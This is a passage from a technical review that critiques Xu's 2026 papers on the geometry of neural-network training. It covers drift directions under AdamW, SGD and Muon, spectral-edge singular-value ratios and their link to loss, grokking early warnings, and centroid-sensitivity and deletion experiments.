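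On that plateau, the momentum run has a first-component share of 98%, but it moves only 0.26 units between steps 2,000 and 2,400, and 0.60 between steps 1,800 and 2,600. Decay of the little that remained of the initial weights would account for about 0.17 and 0.5 of those units, respectively. The check compares the two networks at the same loss, but one was learning rapidly and the other had nearly stopped.

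The AdamW half of the comparison is more informative than Xu suggests. Checkpoints at steps 1, 200 and 400 give PCA only two displacements. For two row-normalized vectors, the first component's share is exactly (1 + |cos|)/2, where cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The share therefore can't fall below 50%, and the reported 77.4% means the two displacements have a cosine of 0.55.

| AdamW checkpoints | Measured share | Noise with warmup and decay |
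|---|---|---|
| 1, 200, 400 | 77.4% | about 68% |
| 1, 200, 400, 600 | 69.2% | about 59% |
| 200, 400, 600 | 81.9% | about 76% |

*Row-normalized shares. The noise column is an estimate for initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.02.*

Xu cites these shares as proof that AdamW's path was already spread over several directions. But the path was unusually straight compared with noise on the same schedule. This agrees with the early alignment in the main runs, which is the best evidence of real drift in those runs.

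### SGD with suitable settings

A fair comparison needs an SGD run that trains the network properly. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) had already found settings for this in *Is your batch size the problem?* They trained a 160-million-parameter language model on 1.3 billion tokens, tuning the learning rate and momentum of both SGD and Adam. SGD came close to Adam at a batch size of 64 sequences and fell behind as the batches grew. With batches of 8 and 16 and very long training, SGD slightly outperformed Adam on models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

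In their longer experiments, they ran SGD with a momentum of 0.98 and learning rates of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, which are 25 to 100 times the learning rate in Xu's momentum run. The longer memory of their momentum makes the effective difference larger still. They also turned off weight decay to avoid side effects. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) likewise traces reported failures of SGD to poor settings and overly large batches, based on a grid search over batch sizes from 1 to 4,096.

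Xu's batches of 128 sequences may be large enough to put SGD at some disadvantage, but they don't explain why the network hardly moves except toward zero. With no weight decay and a learning rate in the range that Srećković and colleagues used, gradients would drive the movement, and the path could well have a dominant direction and plenty of motion in other directions. On ResNet-50, Singh and colleagues found that SGD runs were more directional than a matched random walk, so AdamW isn't necessary for a consistent drift, at least in image networks.

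### Varying AdamW's second-moment coefficient

In the second experiment, Xu kept AdamW as the optimizer and trained the model for 4,000 steps at five values of β₂, with the retrieval weight λ fixed at 2.

| β₂ | Share, row-normalized | Share, raw | Distance moved | Mean alignment | Alignment before step 2,000 | Best retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 68.8% | 83.1% | 120 | 0.243 | 0.368 | 0.951 |
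| 0.95 | 68.3% | 82.5% | 123 | 0.244 | 0.363 | 0.939 |
| 0.90 | 66.7% | 80.8% | 128 | 0.234 | 0.343 | 0.814 |
| 0.80 | 63.8% | 79.0% | 141 | 0.227 | 0.328 | 0.682 |
| 0 | 52.5% | 81.3% | 160,000 | 0.238 | 0.269 | 0.005 |

*Alignments are for 200-step updates.*

Xu interprets the bottom row as AdamW without second-moment normalization, but normalization is still on. Setting β₂ to 0 makes ν equal to the square of the current gradient alone, so the step becomes

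m/(|g| + ε)

The numerator averages about ten recent gradients, and the denominator is the size of the latest one, so a parameter takes a very large step whenever its latest gradient is close to zero. With Gaussian gradients, about one parameter in 1,250 has a gradient below a thousandth of its usual size at any given step. In this model, about 20,000 of the analyzed weights would each take a step of around 200 times the learning rate. At the peak learning rate, one such step is 0.2, ten times the typical initial weight. This is why the distance jumps from 120 to 160,000 and the network learns nothing. To remove the normalization, the experiment would have to divide by a constant instead.

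Even in this broken run, the raw first-component share is 81.3%, in the middle of the other four runs. Only the row-normalized share drops. Xu's claim that concentration falls monotonically as β₂ is reduced holds for row-normalized PCA but not for raw PCA.

The alignment figures conflict as well. For β₂ = 0, the sweep table gives a mean alignment of 0.24, practically the same as at β₂ = 0.95. Another table gives 0.10, and Xu uses that figure in the discussion to claim that alignment halves. The sweep table uses directions fitted to rolling windows, which might account for part of the difference, but Xu doesn't reconcile the two figures. For comparison, a random walk of twenty updates has a mean alignment of 0.20 with its own first component.

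The four usable runs tell a quieter story. Between β₂ = 0.99 and 0.80, the row-normalized share falls by five points, the raw share by four, and the early alignment from 0.37 to 0.33. The trend is consistent, and in the direction that Xu's account predicts. But some of it may come from noise in the denominator. For Gaussian noise, ν is about as reliable as a plain average of

n = (1 + β₂)/(1 − β₂)

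squared gradients, which is 199 at β₂ = 0.99, 39 at 0.95, 19 at 0.90 and 9 at 0.80. Dividing by such an average inflates the mean squared step by about n/(n − 2), if we ignore the overlap between the gradients in m and those in ν. Starting from the measured 123 at β₂ = 0.95, this predicts distances of 120, 127 and 136 for the other three runs. The measured distances are 120, 128 and 141. The formula holds only for n above 2. At β₂ = 0, n is 1, and without ε the mean squared step would be infinite.

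A short memory therefore makes the steps noisier. With noisier steps, the straight-line decay of the initial weights would be a smaller part of the displacement, which would lower the first-component share even if the gradients had no preferred direction. A simulation with random gradients at each β₂ would show how much of the five points this explains.

Xu also reports that retrieval accuracy falls as β₂ decreases, but accuracy varies widely even at the standard β₂ of 0.95. The best accuracy there is 0.43 in the AdamW run of the SGD comparison, 0.78 in the main run with the same seed, and 0.94 in the β₂ sweep. The sweep has only one run per setting, so the drop to 0.81 at β₂ = 0.90 could easily be due to chance.

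β₂ hardly affects how the position along the drift direction grows over time. In the four usable runs, the position grows as the 1.93rd to 1.98th power of time over the first 2,000 steps, then stops growing. In the calculation for the main run, noise with warmup and decay produced nearly the same early growth, so the learning-rate schedule probably sets this pattern. The position kept growing until step 4,000 in the main run, and the earlier stop in the sweep suggests that the sweep's learning rate decayed over 4,000 steps instead of 10,000. This could also explain why the sweep's row-normalized share at β₂ = 0.95 is 68%, compared with 60% at the same point in the main run.

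### Curvature directions under Adam and SGD

Marjankowska, Modugno and Barucca (2026) provide stronger evidence that the optimizer affects the geometry of training, although they don't measure a drift direction. In *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization*, they tracked the direction in which the loss curves most steeply. They trained small three-layer networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) for 100,000 steps, with five random initializations per optimizer. About every 100 steps, they computed the leading eigenvectors of the Hessian on the full dataset.

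To decide when an eigenvector had lost all relation to its earlier direction, they compared the leading eigenvectors of 100 untrained networks. On MNIST, these had a mean absolute cosine of 0.052, nearly twenty times the usual baseline of about 0.003 for uniformly random directions in a network of that size. Random networks with the same architecture evidently share some curvature structure, which would have looked like a remnant of the earlier direction if compared with the usual baseline.

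Under SGD, the leading eigenvector changed more and more slowly and stayed partly aligned with its earlier direction. Under Adam, it kept turning until its similarity to the earlier direction fell to the baseline. The eigenvectors also involved different numbers of parameters. Marjankowska and colleagues measured this by summing the fourth powers of an eigenvector's entries, which gives 1/k when the vector is spread evenly over k parameters. The sum rose to about 0.1 under Adam, equivalent to roughly ten of the 90,000 parameters, and was near 0.0001 under SGD, equivalent to about 10,000.

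These differences persisted under most changes to learning rate and batch size, though localization under Adam failed at small learning rates and both patterns changed in full-batch training. Some of the turning could be eigenvectors swapping order, which can happen easily when their curvatures are nearly equal. In the Adam runs on MNIST, the gaps between the leading eigenvalues sometimes fell below 0.001. Marjankowska and colleagues computed those cases at higher precision, but eigenvectors can still swap order when they are computed accurately.

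The study also measured how closely single steps and accumulated weight changes align with the leading eigenvector. On MNIST, the average alignment was about 0.26 for a gradient but only about 0.05 for an Adam update. As the theory of oscillation predicts, the alignment seen in single steps mostly faded from the weight change accumulated over longer stretches. Xu describes the reverse pattern, in which the sum shows a direction that is hard to see in single steps.

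A theoretical result suggests why Adam might concentrate curvature in a few parameters. Li et al., in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, studied networks that can fit their training data exactly and are trained with randomly perturbed labels. Once SGD has fitted the data, it drifts toward solutions with a small sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries. Li et al. prove that Adam instead reduces the sum of those entries' square roots. Suppose one solution has diagonal entries of 4 and 0, and another has 2 and 2. Both sums are 4, so SGD favors neither, but the square roots add up to 2 for the first and about 2.8 for the second, so Adam favors the first. The proof doesn't cover the networks that Marjankowska and colleagues trained, but Adam's preference is the same there. The result also shows clearly that two optimizers can drift to different solutions on the same loss for reasons unrelated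 to weight decay.

### Muon

Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices, changes the geometry of each step more radically. It accumulates gradients with momentum in a matrix B, takes the singular value decomposition B = USVᵀ, and steps along UVᵀ (*Why Muon Outperforms Adam*, 2026). This sets all the singular values to 1, so a weak pattern in the matrix moves the weights as far as a strong one. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) reports that a single Muon step is full-rank, whereas AdamW needs the whole run to build up the rank of some matrices. Rank here is a property of a single matrix. A full-rank update is still one direction in parameter space, so a run of such updates could have any first-component share up to 100%.

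*AMUSE* measured how much of each update lies along the ten steepest directions of the loss, one per class, in a small network trained on 5,000 MNIST images. Muon's updates had a much smaller component along these directions than those of SGD or AdamW. Comparing Muon's momentum before and after its singular values are equalized showed that the equalization causes the reduction. In the river-valley picture of the loss, this means more of each step goes downstream, along the valley. Because the equalization treats signal and noise alike, it can also enlarge a small leftover component across the valley, which makes the path oscillate.

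Oscillation appears in larger models too. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared Muon with momentum-free SGD on the attention and feed-forward matrices of a 130-million-parameter language model, using AdamW for the other parameters in both cases. Consecutive updates tended to have negative cosine similarity under both optimizers, and the effect was stronger and less steady under SGD. This partial cancellation makes the sum of the updates shorter than a random walk's, so the number of steps needed for a drift to emerge from the noise should depend on the optimizer, even if the drift is the same.

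Some evidence also suggests that the loss itself imposes a pattern common to different optimizers. *Spectral Allocation* (2026) measured the best step size along each singular direction of the update in a 64-million-parameter transformer, using checkpoints from a Muon run and an AdamW run. The profiles had the same overall shape in both runs, with volatile strongest directions and a tolerance for larger steps in the rest, but they varied more between checkpoints under AdamW. To test whether the optimizers also share a drift direction, an experimenter could train one network with each from the same initial weights, subtract the logged weight decay, and compare the two directions.

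## Singular values of recent updates and the course of the loss

With rolling-window SVD, researchers can compare the singular values of recent updates with the loss at each stage of training. Xu calls the largest ratio between consecutive singular values the "spectral edge" and reports that it follows the validation loss, changes when the training data changes and, in small models, collapses before grokking. The link to the loss depends heavily on how Xu chose the ratio and assigned it to a training step, and the lead times for grokking come from measurements of quantities other than this ratio.

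### Four runs with 51 million parameters

Xu trained the TinyStories model from four random seeds for 10,000 steps each, with a checkpoint every 200 steps and windows of ten updates. In every run, σ₂/σ₃ rose from about 1.2 to a peak of 1.58 to 1.91, depending on the seed, between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while 70% to 80% of the total improvement in validation loss occurred. The ratio stayed near its peak until about step 7,000, then fell below 1.2 at step 7,500, give or take 300 steps. The loss levelled off at the same checkpoint or the next one.

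The learning-rate schedule alone doesn't explain the peak. If these runs used the same schedule as Xu's earlier ones, the learning rate fell by about 5% between checkpoints at step 5,000 and by nearly 10% at step 7,500. Perpendicular updates that shrank at those rates would give ratios of about 1.05 and 1.10, which are far below the measured peak and rise while the measured ratio falls. The peak therefore probably reflects movement that several updates had in common. But a falling learning rate also flattens the loss curve, so the schedule could still have determined when the ratio and the loss settled, and four seeds on one schedule can't rule that out.

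When Xu defines the collapse as the period in which the ratio is falling, the ratio and the loss have an average correlation of 0.94 during it. The loss is also falling in that period, and two smooth falling curves correlate strongly whatever their causes. For comparison, t and t² have a correlation of 0.97 over the interval from 0 to 1. During the rise, the correlation is negative because the loss is falling while the ratio increases.

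For whole runs, Xu first subtracts a fitted cubic curve from each series to remove slow trends. The correlations are then weaker, and a simpler measure, drift speed, does about as well. Drift speed is the length of the window's accumulated update divided by the number of updates.

| Seed | σ₂/σ₃ | Drift speed |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.738 | 0.711 |
| 123 | 0.497 | 0.366 |
| 149 | 0.296 | 0.666 |
| 256 | 0.185 | 0.273 |
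| Average | 0.43 | 0.50 |

*Largest absolute correlation with validation loss over the lags tried, for windows of ten updates.*

Each measure wins in two seeds. Xu regards them as complementary, but drift speed has the higher average and needs no SVD.

### A change of training text in GPT-2

In a second experiment, Xu trained GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on the web-text dataset FineWeb up to step 17,600 and then on OpenWebText. The analysis covers 60 checkpoints from step 13,800 to 25,600. The validation loss fell slowly from 3.333 to 3.291 before the switch. It was 3.162 at the first checkpoint after the switch, reached a minimum of 3.095 at step 22,000 and then rose as the model overfitted. The ratio σ₃/σ₄ dropped abruptly around the switch, and its correlation with the loss is 0.87.

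However, Xu chose σ₃/σ₄ because it followed the loss more closely than any other consecutive ratio, and wrote that the correct one "automatically emerges". σ₄/σ₅ came second, with a correlation of 0.86, and σ₂/σ₃, the ratio Xu had used for the smaller model, came last with 0.21. Choosing the ratio this way inflates its correlation, and measuring by how much would require a new run with the ratio fixed in advance.

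Xu defines the spectral edge by the largest ratio, but the ratio that correlates best with the loss is a different one, which averages only 1.08. In a companion theory paper, *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026), Xu reports that the largest ratio for GPT-2 averages 1.73 and is most often σ₂/σ₃. Its correlation with the loss is 0.66, not much above the 0.60 for drift speed.

When the data changed, the learning rate also went from a falling cosine schedule to a constant 3 × 10⁻⁵, and training moved to a different computer. A falling learning rate can by itself raise the ratio. If each update is 7% shorter than the last, perpendicular updates have consecutive ratios of 1.08, the same as the measured average. Once the learning rate is constant and the old updates have left the window, those ratios return to 1. Continuing to train on FineWeb at the new learning rate would show whether the ratio drops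 without a change of data.

Subtracting a cubic curve doesn't solve this problem, because a cubic can't follow a sudden jump, so about a fifth of the jump's variance remains. If two series jump at the same checkpoint, the remainder has the same shape in both. Their correlation could then reach 0.87 even if their other fluctuations were independent, as long as those fluctuations were smaller than about 7% of the jump.

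The ratio does not detect the switch any earlier than the loss does. Its steepest change comes at step 18,000, one checkpoint after the drop in validation loss. Xu acknowledges that at this scale the ratio has no practical advantage over measuring the loss directly. A rise in the ratio also has no fixed meaning, because the ratio's correlation with the loss changes sign during training. Over short stretches, the correlation is about −0.95 before the switch, between 0.70 and 0.90 soon after it, and negative again during overfitting.

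### Whether the ratio leads or follows

The loss changes before the ratio with short windows and after it with longer ones. Xu attributes this "lag flip" to longer windows averaging over more of the training history.

| Updates in window | 51M model: lag | Correlation | GPT-2: ratio | Lag | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 | −0.74 | σ₃/σ₄ | −1 | 0.87 |
| 15 | −2 | −0.09 | – | – | – |
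| 20 | +1 | −0.55 | σ₁/σ₂ | 0 | 0.80 |
| 25 | +4 | −0.15 | – | – | – |
| 30 | – | – | σ₁/σ₂ | +2 | 0.88 |

*Lags in checkpoints of 200 steps. A negative lag means that the loss changes first.*

The pattern is weaker than it looks. In the smaller model, the correlation nearly vanishes at 15 and 25 updates, so the lags there mean little. For GPT-2, the rows use different ratios, because Xu chose the best ratio separately for each window size.

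The result may also depend on how Xu dated the windows. The paper's definition labels a window by its first update, so lengthening the window by ten updates moves its centre five checkpoints later relative to the label. This shifts the measured lag toward a lead even if training is unchanged. Labelling each window by its last update, as anyone monitoring a live run would have to, removes this effect.

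Xu also ran Granger tests, which check whether adding one series' past values improves a forecast of another series based on its own past. With ten updates per window, there was strong evidence that the loss improved forecasts of σ₃/σ₄ (p = 2 × 10⁻¹²) and marginal evidence for the reverse (p = 0.046). With twenty, the ratio significantly improved forecasts of the loss (p = 0.002), but the loss did not significantly improve forecasts of the ratio (p = 0.093). With thirty, both effects were significant, and the evidence was again stronger that the loss improved forecasts of the ratio (p = 0.003) than the reverse (p = 0.032).

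Xu's best argument that σ₃/σ₄ doesn't merely track the loss is a residual test. With ten updates per window, the loss accounts for 88% of the variance of the ratio. After Xu removed that part, the remainder still improved forecasts of later loss (p = 0.018), and the result was stronger with twenty updates (p = 0.007). This is some evidence that the ratio contains extra information, but the test doesn't remove the effect of the learning rate, which influences both series. Xu also advises caution about the p-values because there are only about 50 checkpoints. The windows also overlap heavily, with neighbours sharing nine of their ten updates.

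Xu's split-half check on odd and even updates addresses random error. Most of its mismatches occur between steps 18,200 and 19,400, in windows that mix updates from before and after the switch. Xu also argues that the number of dominant directions can't be an artefact of window size, because it is the same for windows of 10 to 25 updates in the smaller model. In GPT-2, however, the ratio most closely linked to the loss changes from σ₃/σ₄ to σ₁/σ₂ when the window grows from 10 updates to 20.

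### How many directions stand out

The first spectral-edge paper gives two dominant directions for the 51-million-parameter model and three for GPT-2. In the companion paper, Xu gets the same counts when choosing the ratio by its correlation with the loss, but one and two for the two models respectively when using the largest ratio. According to Xu, the largest ratio marks a gap that has already settled, while the next position is an "active frontier" where directions turn fastest. That may be right, but a count chosen using the loss isn't independent evidence that those directions drive the loss.

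The choice of definition also affects a comparison between optimizers. Xu reports one dominant direction for Muon and two for AdamW on the smaller model, although both reached a validation loss of about 1.2. When the largest ratio defines the count, AdamW also has one dominant direction in 78% of windows. The difference between the optimizers might disappear if the same definition were applied to both.

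The two papers disagree about noise as well. The first describes the spectral edge as a boundary between signal and noise. In the companion paper, Xu argues that noise is negligible and that all ten singular values are signal, because even the smallest is 8 to 63 times a detection threshold from random-matrix theory. But the threshold applies to the strength of a signal before noise is added, and the measured singular values include the noise. According to Xu's own formulas, noise with standard deviation ν in each of p parameters produces singular values of about ν√p, while the threshold is ν(p(W−1))^(1/4). Pure noise therefore exceeds the threshold by a factor of

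(p/(W−1))^(1/4)

which is 65 for GPT-2, where Xu sets p to 162 million. The measured median for GPT-2 is 56. Since updates without any signal would pass this test, it doesn't show that noise is negligible.

### An equation for the gap

The companion theory describes how the gap g = σ_k − σ_{k+1} opens and closes. When the window advances, one update enters and another leaves. If the singular directions hardly turn, σ_j² grows by the squared length of the new update along direction j and shrinks by that of the old one. Xu combines this with a model of how gradients change during training and obtains

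dg/dt ≈ −η(h_k − h_{k+1})σ̄ − η(h̄ + ζ)g + ηW(G_k²/σ_k − G_{k+1}²/σ_{k+1})

Here h is the curvature of the loss along a direction, and G is the component of the optimizer's step along that direction before multiplication by the learning rate. Bars denote averages over the two directions, and ζ is the weight decay.

The middle term shrinks any existing gap, and the last term widens it when the optimizer pushes hard enough along direction k. The curvature term opens the gap when h_k is smaller than h_{k+1}. Xu writes that this term can only close the gap, but the same theory predicts that the dominant directions have lower curvature, which would make h_k smaller than h_{k+1}.

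A gap between singular values keeps the dominant directions stable. By the Davis–Kahan theorem, a small change to a symmetric matrix rotates its eigenvectors by at most about the size of the change divided by the gap between the relevant eigenvalues. When two singular values are nearly equal, one new update can mix their directions. Xu interprets a closing gap as a stall in learning and an opening gap as a new direction becoming reliable enough to learn along.

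The equation requires negligible noise, a clear gap and dominant directions that change slowly over a window. The optimizer's rescaling must also share its axes with the Hessian. This holds exactly for SGD. For Adam it holds only if the Hessian is nearly diagonal in the network's own parameters, and Xu doubts that it holds for Muon. Slow change is least plausible when the gap is about to close, which is the event the theory is supposed to explain. For that case, Xu adds a repulsion proportional to 1/g, which stops the two singular values from crossing.

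A more basic problem is that the last term of the equation has the wrong size. Xu calls this term a "crude closure" and adds it to stand for nonlinear effects, because without it the simplified theory predicts that the total signal only decays. Suppose the loss is flat, there is no weight decay, and every update moves a fixed distance along one direction while alternating back and forth by a shorter fixed distance along another. In a window with an even number of updates, each singular value is η√W|G|, and the gap stays constant. The equation instead predicts that the gap grows with every update by 1/η times its size, which is 1,000 times its size at η = 0.001.

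Xu's only direct test of the equation checks whether larger gaps shrink faster. In GPT-2, the correlation between the gap and its rate of change is +0.08, whereas the damping term predicts a negative correlation. Xu calls this result inconclusive because the other terms could mask the damping, and testing those terms would require curvature measurements.

### The claimed warning before grokking

Before Xu's work, *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) proposed using oscillations early in training as an early warning. Xu states that the collapse of the spectral gap precedes grokking by 600 to 1,700 steps. Both numbers come from earlier experiments, not from the singular values of recent updates. Xu (2026) describes those experiments, in which small transformers learned arithmetic modulo 97, in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*.

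The lower end of the range comes from the commutator defect. To measure it, Xu takes a gradient step on batch A and then one on batch B, repeats the two steps in the opposite order from the same starting point, and measures the distance between the two endpoints. That distance, scaled by the lengths of the steps, reflects how strongly the loss surface curves. In twelve runs covering four operations, the defect began to rise 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%, with an average lead of 1,117 steps.

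The 1,700-step lead comes from one run on addition, in which the gap between the second and third singular values of an attention weight matrix had begun to shrink by step 1,400 and the network grokked at step 3,100. These are singular values of the weights, which can change quite differently from those of the updates.

The defect can also give false alarms, since it grew 30- to 50-fold on two operations where the network never generalized. It grew more than 500-fold in the runs that grokked, but the two groups overlapped early in training. Xu concludes that a rising defect is necessary but not sufficient for grokking.

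Xu applied rolling-window SVD to the same tasks, measuring the difference σ₂² − σ₃² over ten updates. In all twelve runs with weight decay, this difference fell by a factor of 15 to 111 between its early peak and grokking. It fell in only one of twelve runs without weight decay. The result is consistent, but comparing the peak with the grokking step doesn't establish how early the fall could have given warning. The two groups also differ in weight decay, which could have caused the fall independently of grokking. Operations that fail to generalize even with weight decay would be a better control. And because the measure is a difference of squares, it would fall 40-fold if every update became 6.3 times shorter. The ratio, which doesn't depend on overall length, averaged 1.4 before grokking and 2.8 in the controls, so the updates were more concentrated in the networks that only memorized.

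The companion paper extends the count to 24 of 24 runs with weight decay and 1 of 24 without. The added tasks include SCAN, which requires translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and Dyck, which requires tracking how deeply parentheses are nested. Xu notes that on these two tasks the gap also declined, though more gradually, in the control runs, none of which grokked. A decline alone is therefore not a reliable warning of grokking.

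In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) found that the commutator defect rose before grokking in all 11 SCAN runs and all 15 Dyck runs in which both events could be dated. The first-component share of the weight trajectory was a less consistent signal, falling before grokking on Dyck but only afterwards on SCAN.

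## Tests against what the network represents

The rolling-window SVD ranks directions by how far the weights move along them, but doesn't measure what that movement does to the network. Xu investigated this in further experiments on small transformers that grok. The leading directions of AdamW's updates are a poor guide to where the network's features change fastest. At grokking, most of the movement along the first direction comes from weight decay. Deleting the leading directions ruins the network, but possibly only because they lie close to the weights themselves.

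### The centroid measure

Near any one input, a network is almost linear, and its derivatives with respect to the input show what the output responds to. In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) summarize these derivatives in a vector called a centroid, which is the sum of the gradients of all the outputs with respect to the input. They propose that the features a network uses appear as linear directions among its centroids. In a trained ResNet-50, for example, the centroids of images with two different textures separated along different directions.

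Xu (2026), in *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories*, uses a simpler centroid μ(x), the gradient of one output with respect to the embedded input x. That output is the network's score for the correct answer. To test a direction v, Xu moves the attention weights a short distance ε both ways along it and measures how much the centroids change:

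A(v) = average over x of ‖[μ(x) at θ + εv − μ(x) at θ − εv] / 2ε‖²

The average covers 1,024 inputs, and ε is 0.5% of the length of the attention weights. The score R is A(v) divided by the median A of 20 random directions, so a direction no better than random scores 1. Because A is a squared length, a score of 9 means the centroids move three times as far as they do along a random direction.

The simplification matters most in the middle of training, when the features are presumably forming. The first principal components of the simple and full centroids have a cosine of only 0.04 halfway through training, compared with 0.79 after grokking.

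### Updates against gradients

Xu trained a separate two-layer transformer on each of four operations modulo 97, with a weight decay of 1.0. One set of directions comes from the last 20 updates, each the change between checkpoints 25 steps apart. The other comes from 20 loss gradients, one per checkpoint, all computed on the same batch of 512 examples. Both scores are averages over the three leading directions.

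| Operation | Updates, peak | Updates, end of training | Gradients, peak in three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 9.0 | 4.3 | 202, 228, 229 |
| a − b | 3.5 | 2.5 | 259, 126, 189 |
| a × b | 3.5 | 1.6 | 327, 101, 217 |
| a² + b² | 3.6 | 1.1 | 115, 109, 139 |

*Scores relative to random directions. The update columns are for the first seed only.*

In the first seed, gradients score 23 to 94 times as high as updates. Xu concludes that updates can hide the directions in which features form, because AdamW mixes in older gradients, rescales each parameter's update and adds weight decay.

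A second experiment, which appears to strengthen the case, trained a single network with a shared body and four output layers on all four operations at once. Its update directions scored between 0.1 and 0.9, worse than random, even though the network grokked every operation. Xu then computed a separate gradient for each operation, and those directions scored about 20 to 45 by the end of training, with multiplication somewhat lower. Xu's explanation is that the shared update is a compromise between four gradients, so it points away from the direction useful for any one operation.

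The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because it replaces updates with gradients and pooled tasks with separate tasks at the same time. In the single-task networks, where no other task interferes, replacing updates with gradients made a difference of 23 to 94 times by itself. A drop from 20–45 to below 1 is no larger than that. Weight decay is also stronger here relative to the gradients' contribution, since the checkpoints are 200 steps apart. If the learning rate is constant, decay shrinks the weights by 18% between checkpoints, compared with 2.5% in the single-task runs. Scoring the gradient of the combined loss would show how much pooling matters, and subtracting decay from the updates before scoring them would show how much decay matters.

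When both are scored from gradients, the multitask network scores 20 to 45, well below the single-task networks' 101 to 327. Xu describes the multitask directions as stronger than those of a single-task network, but that comparison uses gradients for one network and updates for the other.

### The bias toward gradients

Xu acknowledges that the measure favors gradients and calls the high score of a single gradient nearly tautological. Calculating the loss gradient requires the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the weights, and the centroid measures how those outputs change with the input. Both calculations use the same derivatives inside the network, so a step along the gradient tends to move the centroids a lot, whether or not a feature is forming.

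The score also depends on how many gradients go into the window.

| Gradients in window | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak score | 648 | 617 | 394 | 448 | 212 | 140 |

*Addition, first seed. The score is for the leading direction, except at 10, where it is the average of three.*

Xu describes the decline as steady, although the value at 10 breaks the pattern, and attributes it to denoising. But if noise obscured a fixed feature direction, averaging more gradients should make the direction clearer and raise the score, as in the square-root-of-N argument. Every gradient also comes from the same 512 examples, so there is little batch noise to remove. A simpler explanation is that the most sensitive direction changes during training, so older gradients no longer point along it.

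The timing of single-gradient scores also fits poorly with the feature-forming interpretation. A single gradient scores 20 in the untrained addition network, 63 at step 2,000 and 643 at step 3,975, after the network has generalized. The score is highest when the network has little left to learn, and even the untrained network's score matches the low end of the multitask result. Update scores, in contrast, peak before grokking and then fall, roughly as a measure of feature formation should.

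A useful control would be the gradient of a loss with shuffled labels. This gradient uses the same derivatives of the network but contains no information about the task. If it also scored in the hundreds, the comparison would provide little evidence about features.

The score also doesn't account for how much farther the optimizer moves along some directions than others, because it measures the response to a step of fixed length. For addition, the gradient directions score about 23 times as high as the update directions. A step about 4.8 times as long (the square root of 23) along an update direction would change the centroids as much as the fixed-length step along a gradient direction, as long as the response stays linear.

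The narrower result left after these objections is that a network can learn four tasks while being less sensitive to steps along the directions of its largest recent movements than to equal-sized steps in random directions. A dominant direction in the updates is therefore not necessarily the one to which the network's behavior is most sensitive. Whether training needs the high-scoring directions is a separate question. Xu tested it by restricting updates to three directions, an experiment covered in the next section.

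### Gradient and weight decay at grokking

*The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (Xu, 2026) splits AdamW's updates into their gradient and weight-decay parts for two of the tasks from the grokking experiments, Dyck (nested parentheses) and SCAN (command translation). The Dyck network is a two-layer transformer trained on 50 sequences, and the SCAN network is an encoder–decoder transformer trained on 2,048 examples. Xu took the leading direction v₁ of five consecutive updates to the attention weights and split the squared movement along it into gradient and weight-decay parts.

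Before grokking, the gradient part supplied 97.6% of the squared movement on Dyck and 88.7% on SCAN. At grokking, its share fell to 5.3% on Dyck and 0.2% on SCAN, and weight decay supplied the rest. The gradient share stayed low on SCAN, at about 2% late in training, but rose back to 87% on Dyck. That rise doesn't fit the paper's description of a lasting change from learning to compression. Xu accounts for it by putting the two tasks in different classes, "mixed" and "compression", with modular arithmetic in a third. This classification is hard to test because each class contains only one kind of task.

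This kind of change is unsurprising in accumulated updates, because weight decay keeps adding up after the gradients stop pointing in similar directions from step to step.

Xu also reports that the gradient and decay parts push the same way along v₁ at grokking and in opposite ways along the weaker directions, and calls the agreement the signature of the transition. Simple geometry can produce both results. Suppose every update in a window is the same sum of a decay part d and a gradient part g. The leading direction then points along d + g. If d and g are perpendicular, both have a positive component along d + g, so they appear to agree. Their components along any direction perpendicular to d + g must cancel, so there they appear to oppose each other. Real updates vary within a window, but the leading direction still tends to be one along which the two parts reinforce each other.

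Xu also notes that the agreement occurred only in runs that grokked. But the comparison runs had no weight decay, so they had no decay part to test for agreement.

### The deletion puzzle

After grokking, the leading direction seems both irrelevant and essential. When Xu moved the Dyck network's weights slightly along v₁, the output probabilities barely changed. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, never exceeded about 0.00005. Xu then deleted the two leading directions from the attention weights:

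θ → θ − (θ·v₁)v₁ − (θ·v₂)v₂

This deletion reduced accuracy by 0.26 to 0.62, depending on the stage of training, whereas deleting two random directions changed accuracy by less than 0.0001 in each of 20 trials per stage. On SCAN, the deletion reduced the grokked network's accuracy by 0.49.

Xu's explanation is that the network's function depends on the orientation of v₁ but not on displacement along it. But according to the formula, deletion also moves the weights along v₁, by the length of their component in that direction (θ·v₁), and likewise along v₂. The small movement and the deletion may therefore differ mainly in distance.

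The reported curvature supports this explanation for Dyck. The curvature of the loss along v₁ is 0.078, so moving a distance s raises the loss by roughly ½ × 0.078 × s². A movement of 0.04 raises it by about 0.00006, close to the small change that Xu observed. A movement of 5 raises it by about 1, a large increase for a choice among 13 depths. A deletion could plausibly move the weights that far, since the whole parameter vector has a length of about 15 after further training with the same weight decay. The quadratic estimate may fail at that distance, but a direction that looks flat over a short step need not be flat over one a hundred times longer. On SCAN the curvature is only 0.001, so by the same estimate, raising the loss by 1 would take a movement of about 45. The explanation holds there only if the weight vector is long or the loss rises faster than the quadratic estimate.

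The Dyck network's computation also helps explain the puzzle. After grokking, the attention heads in its first layer spread their attention almost evenly over all earlier positions. The average of the earlier tokens gives the fraction of open parentheses so far, from which the network can compute the depth. Shrinking all the attention weights slightly keeps the attention nearly even and the average readable, while removing most of those weights would destroy the average.

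### How close the direction is to the weights

Weight decay acts along the weight vector, so a leading direction produced mostly by decay should lie close to that vector. Deleting it would then remove much of the weights, while deleting a random direction would remove almost nothing.

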